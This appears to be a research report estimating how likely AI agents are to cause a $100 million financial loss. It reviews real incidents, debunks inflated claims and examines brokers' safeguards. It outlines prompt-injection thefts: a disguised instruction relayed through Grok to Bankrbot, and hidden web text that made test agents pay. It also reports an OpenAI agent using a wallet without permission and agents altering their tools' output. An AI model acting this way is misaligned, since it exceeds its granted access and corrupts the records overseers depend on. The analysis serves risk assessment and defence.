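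ForkLog reported a simpler theory from an X user called Branch, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread a raw number from the trading software and sent a thousand times as many. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* gives the same two quantities as fact. Pash's account is more credible because he could inspect the agent's files, though he also has the most to explain. A cap on the size of a single payment would have stopped the transfer under either theory.

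Reports value the gift at about $250,000 or about $441,000 because they use different token prices, roughly 0.48 and 0.84 cents. According to ForkLog, the tokens were worth $250,000 when the agent sent them and $440,000 after the price had risen. SolanaFloor and TokenPost instead give about $441,000 as the value at the time of the transfer. ForkLog is probably right, since the agent posted about giving away "a quarter million dollars" before the price rose. Some reporters may have looked up the transfer later and seen its value at the new price. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) was still using the smaller figure in August.

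The recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for only about $40,000, because there were few buyers and his own sale pushed the price down. The agent would have had the same problem selling them, so $40,000 is a better estimate of what it gave away than either of those figures.

Pash may even have profited overall. The publicity increased trading in LOBSTAR, the agent earned fees on that trading, and its wallet reportedly held more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend. TokenPost reported that some users suspected a stunt, partly because the recipient moved the proceeds to an address that already held a lot of money. This is weak evidence that the incident was staged, but if it was, the best-known example of a financial agent's error was not a real error.

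### Agents that outsiders misled

The first well-known case of manipulation was the Freysa contest of November 2024, in which players paid a fee for each message to an agent that controlled a prize fund and had been instructed never to release it. After hundreds of failed attempts, one player persuaded the agent to pay out about $47,000. The organisers had offered the money as a prize for doing this, so the payout does not count as a loss here. The contest showed that a plain-language instruction is a poor substitute for a limit the agent cannot override.

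The DRB theft on 4 May 2026 involved xAI's chatbot Grok and Bankrbot, a bot that carries out crypto transactions on instructions posted on X. The attacker first widened the permissions of a wallet linked to Grok, then got Grok to pass a disguised instruction to Bankrbot, which transferred 3 billion DRB tokens. Bankr's founder said that no one at xAI administered the wallet and that only Grok's X account controlled it, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. Bankr had created the wallet automatically, so xAI may never have meant Grok to control the money in it.

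Estimates of the sum taken also vary. Hua and colleagues put it at about $150,000, TodayOnChain at $174,000, and the title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* at $200,000. Bankr said 80% of the money came back, which would leave a loss of $30,000 to $40,000. A group representing DRB holders disputed Bankr's account and said the offer to return money came only after people had identified the attacker. The recovery depended on negotiation after the event, not on limits set beforehand, as CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* noted, so an attacker who stayed anonymous could have kept all the money.

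*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security firm Zscaler in July 2026, describes websites that try to make agents pay for something worthless. On one fake software page, text hidden from human visitors presents a $3 payment as a routine licence fee. Zscaler built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it on 26 language models. The agent paid on four of them. The test used no real money, and Zscaler did not identify any agent that had paid the scammers. The scammers' crypto address had received money, but in larger amounts, perhaps from earlier frauds. The page also asks human developers for the $3 fee, so even a payment of that amount would not have proved that an agent was fooled.

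Losing $100 million would take more than 33 million payments of $3 each. The danger is that someone could use the same method on agents that can make much larger payments.

### Mistakes, overspending and faulty code

Agents also spend money without any outsider misleading them. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that on 26 June an internal OpenAI model was updating a crypto trading app and could not get the free tokens it needed to test the app, so it used a wallet without permission. "Robbed" is a strong word, since the tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value, but the same behaviour would count as an error if the money were real.

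More ordinary losses occur when an agent repeats a paid operation until somebody notices the bill. A retry that costs a few cents can add up to thousands of dollars if nothing limits the total. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 confirmed cases between 2023 and 2026 in which agents overran their budgets. It does not estimate how common such overruns are, because it looked specifically for cases where one had happened.

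Agents probably lose money most often through bad trades, but almost none of these losses become public. ForkLog mentions Kevin Xu, a chief executive who told an agent to turn his portfolio into $1 million. The agent produced 25 strategies and over 3,000 reports, and lost everything, though ForkLog does not give the amount. Even a large loss would not count as a single event if it were spread over many separate trades, but one enormous losing trade would.

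Faulty code written by AI has caused a larger loss than any of these. In February 2026 the DeFi lender Moonwell installed an update that treated one token's price in ether, about 1.12, as its price in dollars. The token was worth over $2,000, so traders could repay tiny debts and collect valuable collateral. This left Moonwell with roughly $1.8 million of unpaid loans. Moonwell's public code records listed the AI model Claude as a co-author of the update.

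Moonwell's loss still does not meet the causal test for an agent, because people reviewed the code and the service's members voted to install it. The model was only an assistant, like a model that helps a thief find a flaw. A loss from such an update would meet the test if an agent wrote, approved and installed the update by itself. Losses from AI-written code will also be hard to count, because most software now contains some of it and people can seldom tell from a bug whether a person or a model wrote the code.

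The table lists the cases involving deployed agents. No documented loss has come from herding.

| Case | Route | Headline amount | Realised loss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa, November 2024 | Manipulation | About $47,000 | None, since the money was a prize | Public contest and payment |
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | Error | $250,000 to $441,000 | About $40,000 | Public transfer, cause known mainly from the owner |
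| DRB theft, May 2026 | Manipulation | $150,000 to $200,000 | $30,000 to $40,000 if 80% came back | Public transfer, disputed recovery |
| OpenAI test wallet, June 2026 | Error | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | OpenAI's own report |
| Hidden web text, July 2026 | Manipulation | $3 per payment | None confirmed | Test without real money |
| Budget overruns, 2023–2026 | Error | Up to thousands of dollars each | Same | 63 cases with statements from users or developers |

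### The $45 million exploit

Two claims on company websites would change this record if they were true. Noda's *The $45M AI Agent Exploit That Changed DeFi Security Forever* describes an attack on several AI trading agents in April 2026. The attackers supposedly fed the agents false prices and took more than $45 million when the agents traded on them faster than anyone could intervene. That loss by manipulation would be about a hundred times Lobstar Wilde's loss at its higher valuation.

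Noda does not identify a victim, an address or a transaction. This is odd for a theft on a public blockchain, where analysts routinely record losses of even a few thousand dollars. The post is also inconsistent about who did what, since its first sentence describes an agent draining the money itself.

The same post lists the January theft from Step Finance, a service for tracking investments on Solana, as a separate AI-related loss of about $40 million. Its third case is a $5 million loss at Makina Finance. These two losses add up to $45 million, which may be the source of the headline figure.

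According to Noda, AI agents with excessive permissions transferred more than 261,000 SOL in the Step Finance theft. But the company said the loss was "a result of our executive team's devices being compromised" and did not mention AI agents in its statement, which is quoted in Tom's Hardware's *$40 million worth of crypto stolen from Step Finance* (2026). The security firm Halborn thinks the attackers probably obtained the executives' keys or tricked them into approving harmful transactions; either method would have let them transfer the SOL without an agent.

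Even the $40 million figure is uncertain. Rekt's *Step Finance* found only one theft on the blockchain, worth about $27.3 million at the time, and could not account for the rest. The Block's *Step Finance shuts down following $40 million security breach* (2026) reports that Step Finance recovered about $4.7 million, failed to find new funding and announced its closure in February. The loss exceeded $10 million by either estimate, but it should be classed as a theft using stolen keys rather than a loss caused by an agent.

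Another $45 million figure, from scams that involved no trading agent, is easy to confuse with this one. In May 2025 the blockchain investigator ZachXBT reported that customers of the exchange Coinbase had lost that much to scams in a single week (*$45M Stolen From Coinbase Users in Weeklong Scam Wave*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the scammers used stolen customer data and posed as Coinbase staff.

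### The "Agent Flash Crash"

The other claim concerns herding. *AI Agents Cause First Major Financial Trading Incident*, on the website of CallSphere, a company that sells AI voice agents, describes a crash on 11 March 2026. At 10:23 a.m., at least 23 agents at six firms supposedly sold shares in three chip companies within two seconds of an analyst's pessimistic note. In this account, the S&P 500 fell 2.3% in 47 seconds, erasing about $500 million of market value, and prices recovered almost completely within four minutes. Stop-loss orders and forced sales left investors with $47 million of permanent losses.

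The numbers cannot be right. The companies in the S&P 500 were worth more than $50 trillion, so a 2.3% fall would have been a paper loss of over $1.1 trillion, more than 2,000 times the stated $500 million. That figure is also too low if it refers only to the smaller technology shares. The three chip companies supposedly fell by 18% to 24%, so if their shareholders lost no more than $500 million, the three together were worth less than $2.8 billion. That would be small for even one mid-cap company, and all three are described as mid-cap.

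American market rules are a further problem. The price bands introduced after the 2010 crash should have stopped three shares from dropping that far in 47 seconds. A trading pause would have lasted five minutes, longer than the entire recovery.

The official response is just as doubtful. CallSphere says the SEC published a preliminary report on 14 March and its chair, Caroline Crenshaw, announced new rules on 15 March. Those dates fell on a weekend, and the chair was Paul Atkins. Crenshaw was a former commissioner. Three days would also have been quick for the SEC, which in 2010 needed more than three months just to assemble the share orders from one afternoon.

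The story that the SEC blamed AI agents for a crash in March is almost certainly invented, and a forecast should give it no weight. In November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr was still discussing herding by AI agents as a potential danger. He would have had little reason to describe it that way if the SEC had already blamed agents for a crash.

Counting both claimed losses, $47 million and $45 million, would give two events above the lowest threshold in the two years since Freysa, or one a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such loss in the next year is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. No loss above that threshold has been confirmed. Zero events in two years is compatible with any rate up to about 1.5 a year, so the confirmed record does not show that the risk is low, but it does not support the 63% estimate.

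### Missing losses and mistaken ones

Both of the larger confirmed losses happened on public blockchains, and both agents took their instructions publicly on X. By contrast, if a company's internal payment agent sends $300,000 to the wrong supplier, the company can correct its accounts without disclosing the mistake. The public record therefore probably overstates crypto's share of agents' losses and omits many losses in ordinary business.

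Victims also have little reason to bring a public claim against the developer. Hua and colleagues point out that standard business terms introduced by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 cap each company's liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A customer who pays $2,400 a year for an agent that loses $300,000 would normally recover at most $2,400, so a lawsuit would rarely be worth its cost.

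Even a victim who wants to prove what happened may lack the records. Hua and colleagues tested whether automatic rules could detect policy violations from the logs that agents already keep. In tests with simulated airline and retail customers, two models broke at least one policy in 274 conversations, and the rules detected a violation in 49 of them, or 18%. When the researchers changed the software to record permissions and similar facts explicitly, the number detected rose to 164, or 60%.

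An agent may also interfere with the evidence. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed transcripts from an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Hua and colleagues, METR found that the agents had altered their tools' output in about 7% of those transcripts.

Incident databases cannot correct for any of this, because they mostly collect news stories. The AI Incident Database's entry on the DRB theft rests on two articles whose figures differ by $50,000. The OECD's AI-generated entries tend to overstate losses. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, its entry on Lobstar Wilde, gives only the $441,000 value. *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), its entry on the DRB theft, gives the full amount taken without deducting the money returned. Adding up these entries would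 give a total more than seven times the realised loss.

The monitor can also count a test as a loss. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* attributes "financial losses" to the websites that Zscaler studied, although Zscaler's agents paid only in a sandbox. A keyword search can similarly return losses that no agent caused. Pogorelec (2026), in *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords*, describes malware disguised as a trading agent. People who installed it lost control of their wallets.

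Under-reporting and over-attribution affect different sizes of loss, so they do not cancel out. Missing cases are mostly small or medium-sized, since a loss of $100 million is hard to hide. False cases tend to be large, because a company selling security or AI services gets more attention from a $45 million exploit than from a $40,000 mistake. A forecaster should expect many more small losses than the record contains and be suspicious of any large loss without a named victim.

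### From small losses to large ones

The standard way to extrapolate from small losses to large ones is to assume a power law, a common model for heavy-tailed data. If N₀ losses a year exceed an amount x₀, the number that exceed a larger amount x is

N(x) = N₀ × (x ÷ x₀)^(−α)

where a smaller α means a heavier tail. The trading program faults counted earlier give a very rough idea of α. Four cost at least $10 million and one of them at least $100 million, so a tenfold increase in size cut the number to a quarter, which gives an α of about 0.6.

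In the two years since Freysa, agents have caused two losses with headline values above $100,000 (Lobstar Wilde and DRB), an average of one a year. The table shows extrapolations from that rate and from a rate ten times higher, in case only one loss in ten is on the public record.

| α | Share of losses over $100,000 that exceed $100 million | Yearly rate over $100 million, from 1 loss a year | Yearly rate over $100 million, from 10 losses a year |
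|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 32 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 63 | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The results range from one major incident every thousand years to one every three years. Two cases are too few to narrow that range, and neither loss reached $100,000 at realised values.

The formula also does not account for the fact that an agent cannot lose more than it can move, including anything it can borrow. Lobstar Wilde could not have lost $100 million however badly it malfunctioned. The absence of large losses among agents with small wallets is therefore almost no evidence about the risk from agents with large ones.

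The small cases are more useful for showing what share of the available money an agent can lose. Lobstar Wilde tried to give away about $320 and sent every LOBSTAR token it had. The DRB thief drained all the DRB from the wallet with one instruction. No limit stopped either transfer, so the size of the loss depended on how much the wallet held. The same fault in an agent with unrestricted control of $200 million could cause a major incident in a single payment, though an owner with that much at stake would be more likely to set a limit.

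## How much money AI agents can now move

The agents that lost money in 2026 controlled small wallets, so their losses could not be large. Forecasting a larger loss requires knowing how much money agents control in each market. The best-documented figures come from Robinhood, an American broker with about 29 million customers. In late October 2026, those customers held a little over $250 million in accounts that AI agents can trade. An event confined to these accounts would be a major incident only if they lost at least 40% of that money.

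Interest in trading agents is much easier to measure than the money they put at risk, but it is a poor substitute. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports that the most widely used academic design for a trading agent has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers share code and bookmark projects. It also reports that the public code for seven such designs doesn't include the part that would send an order to a market, so people can bookmark or download one without putting any money at risk.

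### Robinhood's agentic accounts

Robinhood opened its platform to AI agents on 27 May 2026. A customer opens a separate "agentic" account, moves money into it and connects an outside agent such as Claude or ChatGPT. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI tools act on other companies' services. In late September the company announced agents that run inside its own app and need no technical setup. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers can choose among OpenAI and Anthropic models, and that one of the cheaper models, GPT-6 Luna, is free until the end of the year. That offer could lead many customers to run their agents on the same model, which would make herding more likely.

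Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July, according to The Information. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced that over 150,000 people, about 0.5% of its customers, had one. Finder puts the figure at about 200,000 but gives no date.

The number of accounts more than doubled in the twelve weeks to late September, but new openings fell from roughly 1,800 a day to about 900. The keenest customers probably signed up first. Chief executive Vlad Tenev said in October that use and trading were accelerating. That may be true of activity in existing accounts, or of the new in-app agents, but the account numbers up to September do not show it.

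Tenev also gave the $250 million figure in an earnings call on 27 October, according to 金融界's Chinese transcript, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The transcript contains some errors, including two different subscriber counts for the same service, but the amount is plausible. It averages about $1,700 per account if there are 150,000 accounts, or $1,250 if there are 200,000. Robinhood's customers hold nearly $400 billion in total, an average of about $14,000 each. A figure for a single date is not enough to calculate how fast the money in agentic accounts is growing.

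Robinhood told The Information in July that customers were mostly using the accounts for experiments, which fits the low balances. Some compared an agent's results with their own or set several agents against one another. Others seemed to want an agent mainly for research, so some of the $250 million may belong to people who place their own trades.

Robinhood also reported that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. Using a tool can just mean asking for a share price or a balance, though Roberts describes these uses as transactions. Finder reports that agents had traded about $1.6 billion in total by mid-November. If they had made 30 million trades a day for even one week, the average trade would have been worth less than $8, so nearly all of the uses must be requests for information.

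Agents were allowed to trade only shares in May, but by mid-November they could also buy options and crypto, according to Finder. They still could not trade futures, place orders that combine several options, or transfer, stake or lend crypto. An agent that only buys options can lose no more than it paid for them.

The ban on transfers is probably the most valuable of these restrictions. The thief who emptied the DRB wallet in May needed the agent to send tokens to another address, which a Robinhood agent cannot do. A thief would have to make money through the market instead, for example by tricking agents into buying an obscure token he was selling.

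### From account balances to market impact

The exposure E of a group of accounts is

E = N × b × u

where N is the number of accounts, b is the average balance and u is the share of the money that agents can trade without approval. The value of u is unknown. Robinhood's in-app agents ask for approval of each trade unless the customer switches this off, while outside agents can trade without it if their owners allow them to. If u is one half, 150,000 accounts with an average of $1,667 give an exposure of $125 million.

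If investors trade $800 billion of American shares a day, they trade an average of about $2 billion a minute. If every unsupervised agent sold everything in the same minute, the sales would equal about 6% of that average. The fund whose order probably triggered the 2010 flash crash sold more than thirty times as much as the agents would, though over a longer period.

The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions. The last column gives the share of the exposed money that the agents' owners would have to lose for losses to reach $100 million. In a crash, other investors would lose money too, so the owners could lose a smaller share.

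| Assumptions | Exposure | Share of a day's US share trading | Loss needed to reach $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current accounts, 10% unsupervised | $25 million | 0.003% | Impossible |
| Current accounts, half unsupervised | $125 million | 0.016% | 80% |
| Current accounts, all unsupervised | $250 million | 0.03% | 40% |
| 5% of customers, current average balance, half unsupervised | $1.2 billion | 0.15% | 8% |
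| 5% of customers, $14,000 each, half unsupervised | $10 billion | 1.3% | 1% |

At 1,000 new agentic accounts a day, Robinhood would need about three and a half years to reach 5% of its customers, though the in-app agents could shorten that considerably. Even without new accounts, exposure would be more than eight times higher if existing customers moved their average total balance of $14,000 into agentic accounts.

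The agents' combined sales are too small to move the whole market, but they could move the share price of one small company. Suppose agents hold $6 million of a stock that normally trades $20 million a day, and they all sell within a minute. The price would probably collapse, but the agents' owners could not lose more than their $6 million. Other shareholders would have to lose at least another $94 million to make it a major incident.

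A mistake by one agent with $1,700 would also not cause a major incident. That would require about 60,000 average accounts to lose everything because of a single trigger, such as a faulty update to a popular model or false information in a shared data feed. Robinhood's new Agent Apps, which let customers subscribe their agents to data from 11 companies, could provide such a feed. One of the apps looks for shares that are becoming popular on social media, so someone could try to mislead thousands of agents at once by flooding social media with posts about a share.

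### Other brokers and payment cards

According to Finder, the broker Webull lets agents trade a wider range of products than Robinhood does, including futures, and has opened the service to all its American clients. Futures involve leverage, so an agent could lose more than the money in the account. The brokers eToro and Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase also let customers connect agents. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* notes that the older brokers Schwab and E*TRADE do not, and attributes their caution to fear of risk and questions about regulation.

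It is unclear how many agents operate at these other firms or how much money the agents control. If the firms together held three times as much in agentic accounts as Robinhood, the total for retail brokerage would be about $1 billion. An event would then qualify only if the accounts lost a tenth of their value, which could happen if crypto or options prices fell sharply. However, such a loss would not meet the causal test if the customers would have bought the same assets without the agents.

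Agents can also pay for purchases. Robinhood gives a customer's agent a virtual credit card. The customer can set a monthly spending cap and can delete the card at any time. Fortune (2026) reports that the payment firms Stripe and Ramp also offer virtual cards for agents, and that Visa and Mastercard provide processing and security services for them. But Breeden said in June that consumers and merchants have so far mainly used agents for recommendations, while people still make the payment.

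Spending limits make a very large loss through cards unlikely. If every card had a limit of $500 a month, a thief would have to drain 200,000 cards in the same month to take $100 million. Card companies also watch for unusual patterns and can often reverse fraudulent payments, so many small thefts from cards are much more likely than one major incident.

### Agents with crypto wallets

Crypto wallets are riskier than brokerage accounts because an agent with the private key can usually send the whole balance anywhere, and nobody can reverse the transfer. The Lobstar Wilde and DRB wallets were small, but they are only the cases that became public. There is no established figure for the total that agents control on blockchains.

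Companies that sell tools for crypto agents sometimes advertise a count of "active agents". These counts are poor evidence of how much money is exposed because they usually measure addresses or registered names. One person with 500 wallets holding $5,000 in total would be counted as 500 agents, while a fund that let one agent control $200 million would be counted as one. The count may also include trading programs with fixed rules, and "active" might mean anything from a trade every minute to one transaction in the past month.

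Trading volume is no better a measure of how much money agents can move. Robinhood launched its own blockchain in July, and by late October its users had traded over $100 billion on decentralised exchanges there, 400 times the amount in the company's agentic accounts. That total doesn't separate trades by any AI agents from those by people and conventional programs. It also counts the same money again each time it is traded.

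A useful count would include only wallets that a language model can empty without a second signature, and would value their contents at what a quick sale would bring. A token's last traded price can be misleading, as it was for Lobstar Wilde's gift. A vendor could truthfully report that its agents hold $1 billion of obscure tokens even if nobody could sell them for $100 million.

### Trading firms are holding back

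Banks and investment funds control far more money than Robinhood's customers, but they seem reluctant to hand it over to agents. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, such as research. She cited a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body. She did not say what share of firms use agents to trade or how much money is involved.

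The review gives the view of practitioners, who know what their own trading desks do. But their firms have little reason to tell an industry body about a profitable new strategy, so the review is better evidence of normal practice than of what the most adventurous firms are doing.

*Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders in November similarly expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them employed for a while. Traders have an interest in believing this, and an agent could manage part of a portfolio without replacing anyone. Michael Barr also described herding by agents as a potential danger in remarks that month.

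Most institutions probably do not yet let agents trade large sums on their own, but the first major incident depends on the boldest institution, not the typical one. A hedge fund that let an agent trade $500 million on its own would have twice the exposure of all Robinhood's agentic accounts combined, and a survey of a hundred other funds would not reveal it.

Institutional exposure is also hard to measure because definitions vary. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites RockAlpha and Composer as language-model agents that already manage real money, but Finder describes Composer as a rules-based tool that runs strategies the customer has already reviewed. If Finder is right, money in Composer does not belong in the total. The total can also miss some exposure when an agent is labeled as a "research" tool but its signals go straight into a trading program.

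### Company payments and bank deposits

An agent in a company's treasury department could cause a major incident with a single payment, because large companies routinely transfer more than $100 million at a time. It is unclear how many companies let agents make such transfers. Many firms require a second employee to approve any large transfer, and that employee would catch a misread invoice if they checked it. The danger would rise sharply if a company replaced both employees with agents, especially if the two agents ran on the same model and misread the invoice in the same way.

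Moving a deposit to another bank does not itself lose any money, but a sudden run could cause losses. If a million of a bank's customers each had an agent that moved $20,000 to whichever bank seemed safest, a false rumour could drain $20 billion from that bank within minutes. The bank would lose money if it had to sell assets cheaply to repay them. Such a run would require consumers to let agents move their savings without approval. Breeden observes that people still make most payments themselves, which suggests that few consumers allow this yet.

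### Limits, approvals and kill switches

Robinhood's strongest safeguard is the separate account, because the customer decides in advance how much the agent can lose. Roberts reports that customers can also limit how much an agent trades at a time. They get a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. Robinhood (2026) said in its May launch announcement that customers could also choose to approve every card purchase.

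Asking customers to approve trades is a weaker safeguard. Approval is on by default for the in-app agents, but customers who want an agent to trade overnight have a reason to turn it off. Robinhood plans to add a feature, Loops, that will let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock. Even customers who keep approval on may stop reading the requests, as Citigroup's trader did with the 711 warnings in 2022.

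It also matters whether the broker or the agent enforces the approval. In mid-November, Finder reported that Robinhood was still introducing its own approval step for outside agents. Customers who don't have it yet can only instruct the agent to ask first, and the language model might lose that instruction after a crash or fail to follow it after reading a hidden message. If the broker blocks unapproved orders, an agent's mistaken order cannot reach the market without the customer's approval.

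Published designs for trading agents rarely include such independent limits. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reviewed 15 academic designs, and none of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. None of the seven designs with public code enforces a limit on positions or losses outside the model. A developer who connects one of these designs to a broker can at least rely on the broker's safeguards, but a developer who adapts one to control a crypto wallet would have to build safeguards separately.

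A kill switch works only if somebody uses it in time. Robinhood warns customers that AI-driven strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. A notification is unlikely to help a customer who is asleep, and HanMag's trading program ruined the firm within minutes. An automatic loss limit would be more reliable. For example, the broker could suspend any agent that lost 10% of its account in a day.

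An outside agent can trade only in its separate account, but it can read the balances, positions, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. A thief who took over the agent could pass these details to scammers, who might then impersonate Robinhood and persuade the customer to send money from another account, where the agent's trading limits would not apply.

Existing rules on brokers' controls give only partial protection. The Market Access Rule requires checks that would stop a single agent from sending an exchange an order that is far too large. But if 50,000 agents each sell $1,000 of the same share, every order is small and within the means of the agent's owner. A broker would have to look at the orders together to notice the problem, and the agents' owners might use several different brokers.

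In June 2026 a group of House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman wrote to SEC chair Paul Atkins to ask how his agency oversees trading by agents. They sent 13 questions, some about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior", and requested answers by 31 July. FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, had already listed agents that act without human validation as an emerging risk in its 2026 oversight report, according to Finder.

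Banks may be less prepared than brokers. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a survey by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance software, in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or protocols for reporting failures. The figure is hard to interpret because it combines two shortcomings, so a bank with a working kill switch might still be among the 72%. It also covers AI models in general, and a bank that uses AI only to summarise documents has much less need for a kill switch than one whose agents make payments. The survey is evidence of poor preparation but doesn't measure how much money is at risk.

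### Who bears the loss

Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy $200 of Ford shares and the agent buys $2,000 worth. If the price falls by 10% before he notices, he loses $200 instead of $20. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* leaves that loss with the customer, who must "assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents". Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* adds that the company does not control, supervise, monitor or audit outside agents.

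These terms may not settle the matter, and Roberts calls the legal position unclear. Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice and compares using one to asking the internet or a friend. That comparison is reasonable for agents that customers bring from elsewhere, but less convincing for the in-app agents, because Robinhood chooses which models to offer, builds them into its app and offers data subscriptions for them. A court could decide that Robinhood owes customers who use the in-app agents more care.

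A claim against the AI developer would probably recover little because standard business terms cap liability. The customer of an in-app agent may not have a contract with the developer. For payments, Breeden said that regulators and industry still had to work out how to settle disputes and assign liability for mistakes and fraud. The British government plans to consult on how payment rules should change for AI agents. A crypto owner whose agent sends tokens to a stranger can usually claim only from the stranger.

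At a bank or trading firm, the owners usually bear the first losses, as Knight's shareholders did. If an agent trades with borrowed money and loses more than the firm has, lenders and other market participants may have to cover the rest. Firms that risk their own capital have a strong reason to limit their agents, which may partly explain why institutions are moving slowly. A broker has less reason to set limits when its customers bear the losses, and it earns more when those customers trade more.

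Liability may affect whether anyone recognises a major incident. If one faulty update emptied 60,000 agentic accounts of average size, customers would lose $100 million, but only about $1,700 each. Few would find it worthwhile to sue alone, and each might blame their own instructions. Robinhood says its support staff can compare what a customer asked an agent to do with what the agent did, so the company could work out the total loss by combining those records.

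## Theory and simulated markets

No faulty update has yet emptied thousands of agents' accounts at once, so evidence about such an event has to come from theory and simulated markets. These can show how small errors or sales might add up to a large loss, but they don't start from data on what agents do with real money. It therefore matters how much of each result comes from its assumptions.

### Errors that many agents share

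Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt they would then fail to recover and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this formula to AI agents. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, though the paper gives only their own views. For a single agent,

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

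The probability of a harmful decision grows with the number of decisions an agent makes before anyone checks them. If each decision has a chance h of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful decision in T is 1 − (1 − h)^T. For an agent that makes 100 payments a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, that is about 1% a day. Reach is the amount of money the agent can affect, and severity is the share of it that nobody recovers. If the reach is $200,000 and the severity is 50%, a harmful payment costs $100,000 and the expected harm is about $1,000 a day.

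Multiplying the averages of three factors underestimates expected loss if the factors rise together. An attacker raises all three at once by making harmful actions more likely, hiding them and gaining access to more money. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, the true expected loss was $1,775 per customer session, more than twice the $838 calculated from separate averages.

Suppose 1,000 agents each have that 1% daily chance of a mistake costing $100,000. On average they make ten mistakes a day, whether or not the mistakes are related. If the mistakes are independent, most days have close to ten. If all the agents share one fault, such as misreading a certain date format, no agent makes a mistake on 99% of days, and all 1,000 do on the other 1%.

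| How the mistakes are related | Mistakes on an ordinary day | Average on the worst 1% of days | Loss on those days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | About 10 | About 19 | $1.9 million |
| Half from a shared fault | About 5 | About 500 | $50 million |
| All from a shared fault | 0 | 1,000 | $100 million |

Spreading money over more agents reduces the risk from independent mistakes but not from a shared fault. Nagaraj and Lee prove this for the average loss on the worst days. As the number of agents grows, the average loss per agent on the worst share w of days approaches

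Mp ÷ w + μ

where M is what the shared fault costs each agent, p is the fault's probability (no larger than w) and μ is the average loss from independent mistakes. With M at $100,000, p and w both at 1% and no independent mistakes, the result is $100,000 per agent, whether there are a thousand agents or a million.

The paper also reports a simulation of 256 agents. To cover losses on all but the worst 1% of occasions, an owner had to set aside $153 per agent if the agents were independent and $782 per agent if they all ran on one shared model. The owner of a single agent had to set aside $2,245, more than the $782 because even agents on one model did not always fail together.

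Real agents probably fall between these extremes. Two agents running on the same model can have different instructions and data, while agents running on different models can share a fault if they rely on the same data feed or broker's interface.

### Cascades

Agents can also set one another off. Suppose each forced sale lowers the price enough to trigger n more forced sales of the same size, on average. Those trigger n² more, and so on, which gives a total of

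1 + n + n² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − n)

times the first sale. With n at 0.5 the total is twice the first sale, and with n at 0.9 it is ten times as large. If losses grow in proportion, a first sale that cost investors $10 million would become a $100 million incident at n = 0.9. A forecaster would need to know n very precisely, because raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the total again. When n reaches 1, the sales continue until the holders have nothing left to sell or new buyers appear.

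Nagaraj and Lee find the same multiplier for agents that respond to one another. Such responses increase the average loss, but in a large group they don't create unusually bad days by themselves, because independent mistakes have already cancelled out. They do create such days if agents follow one another more closely under stress. If each agent passes on 20% of the others' average loss on calm days and 80% in a panic, the multiplier rises from 1.25 to 5, so average losses quadruple even if no two agents share a model.

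A harmful instruction could also spread between agents that read each other's messages. If each affected agent passes it to fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out. If that average, β, is above 1, the outbreak can reach a share S of all agents, where S = 1 − exp(−βS). S is about 58% at β = 1.5 and 80% at β = 2. Dividing the agents into ten equal groups that cannot communicate with each other would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to a tenth of those shares.

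Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration and ask readers to treat them "as existence proofs of structure, not as forecasts". Gong proposes another stylised model, in which the danger depends less on how intelligent the agents are than on how institutions distribute, connect and govern them. Gong also studies how share prices react to AI announcements, but acknowledges that this does not validate the model.

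### Three models and a fake headline

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, by Wang and Saxena, puts the decisions of real language models into a simulated market. Wang and Saxena first rated 15 published designs for trading agents with a checklist called FARSIGHT. Twelve of the 15 received no credit on at least one of four measures: foreseeing a crash, reacting quickly, limiting losses and recovering afterwards. None of the designs, as published, both records where its news came from and waits for a second source.

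A company that adopts one of these designs should check the software as well as the paper. One paper describes a separate risk agent and an automatic limit on losses, but its public code contains neither.

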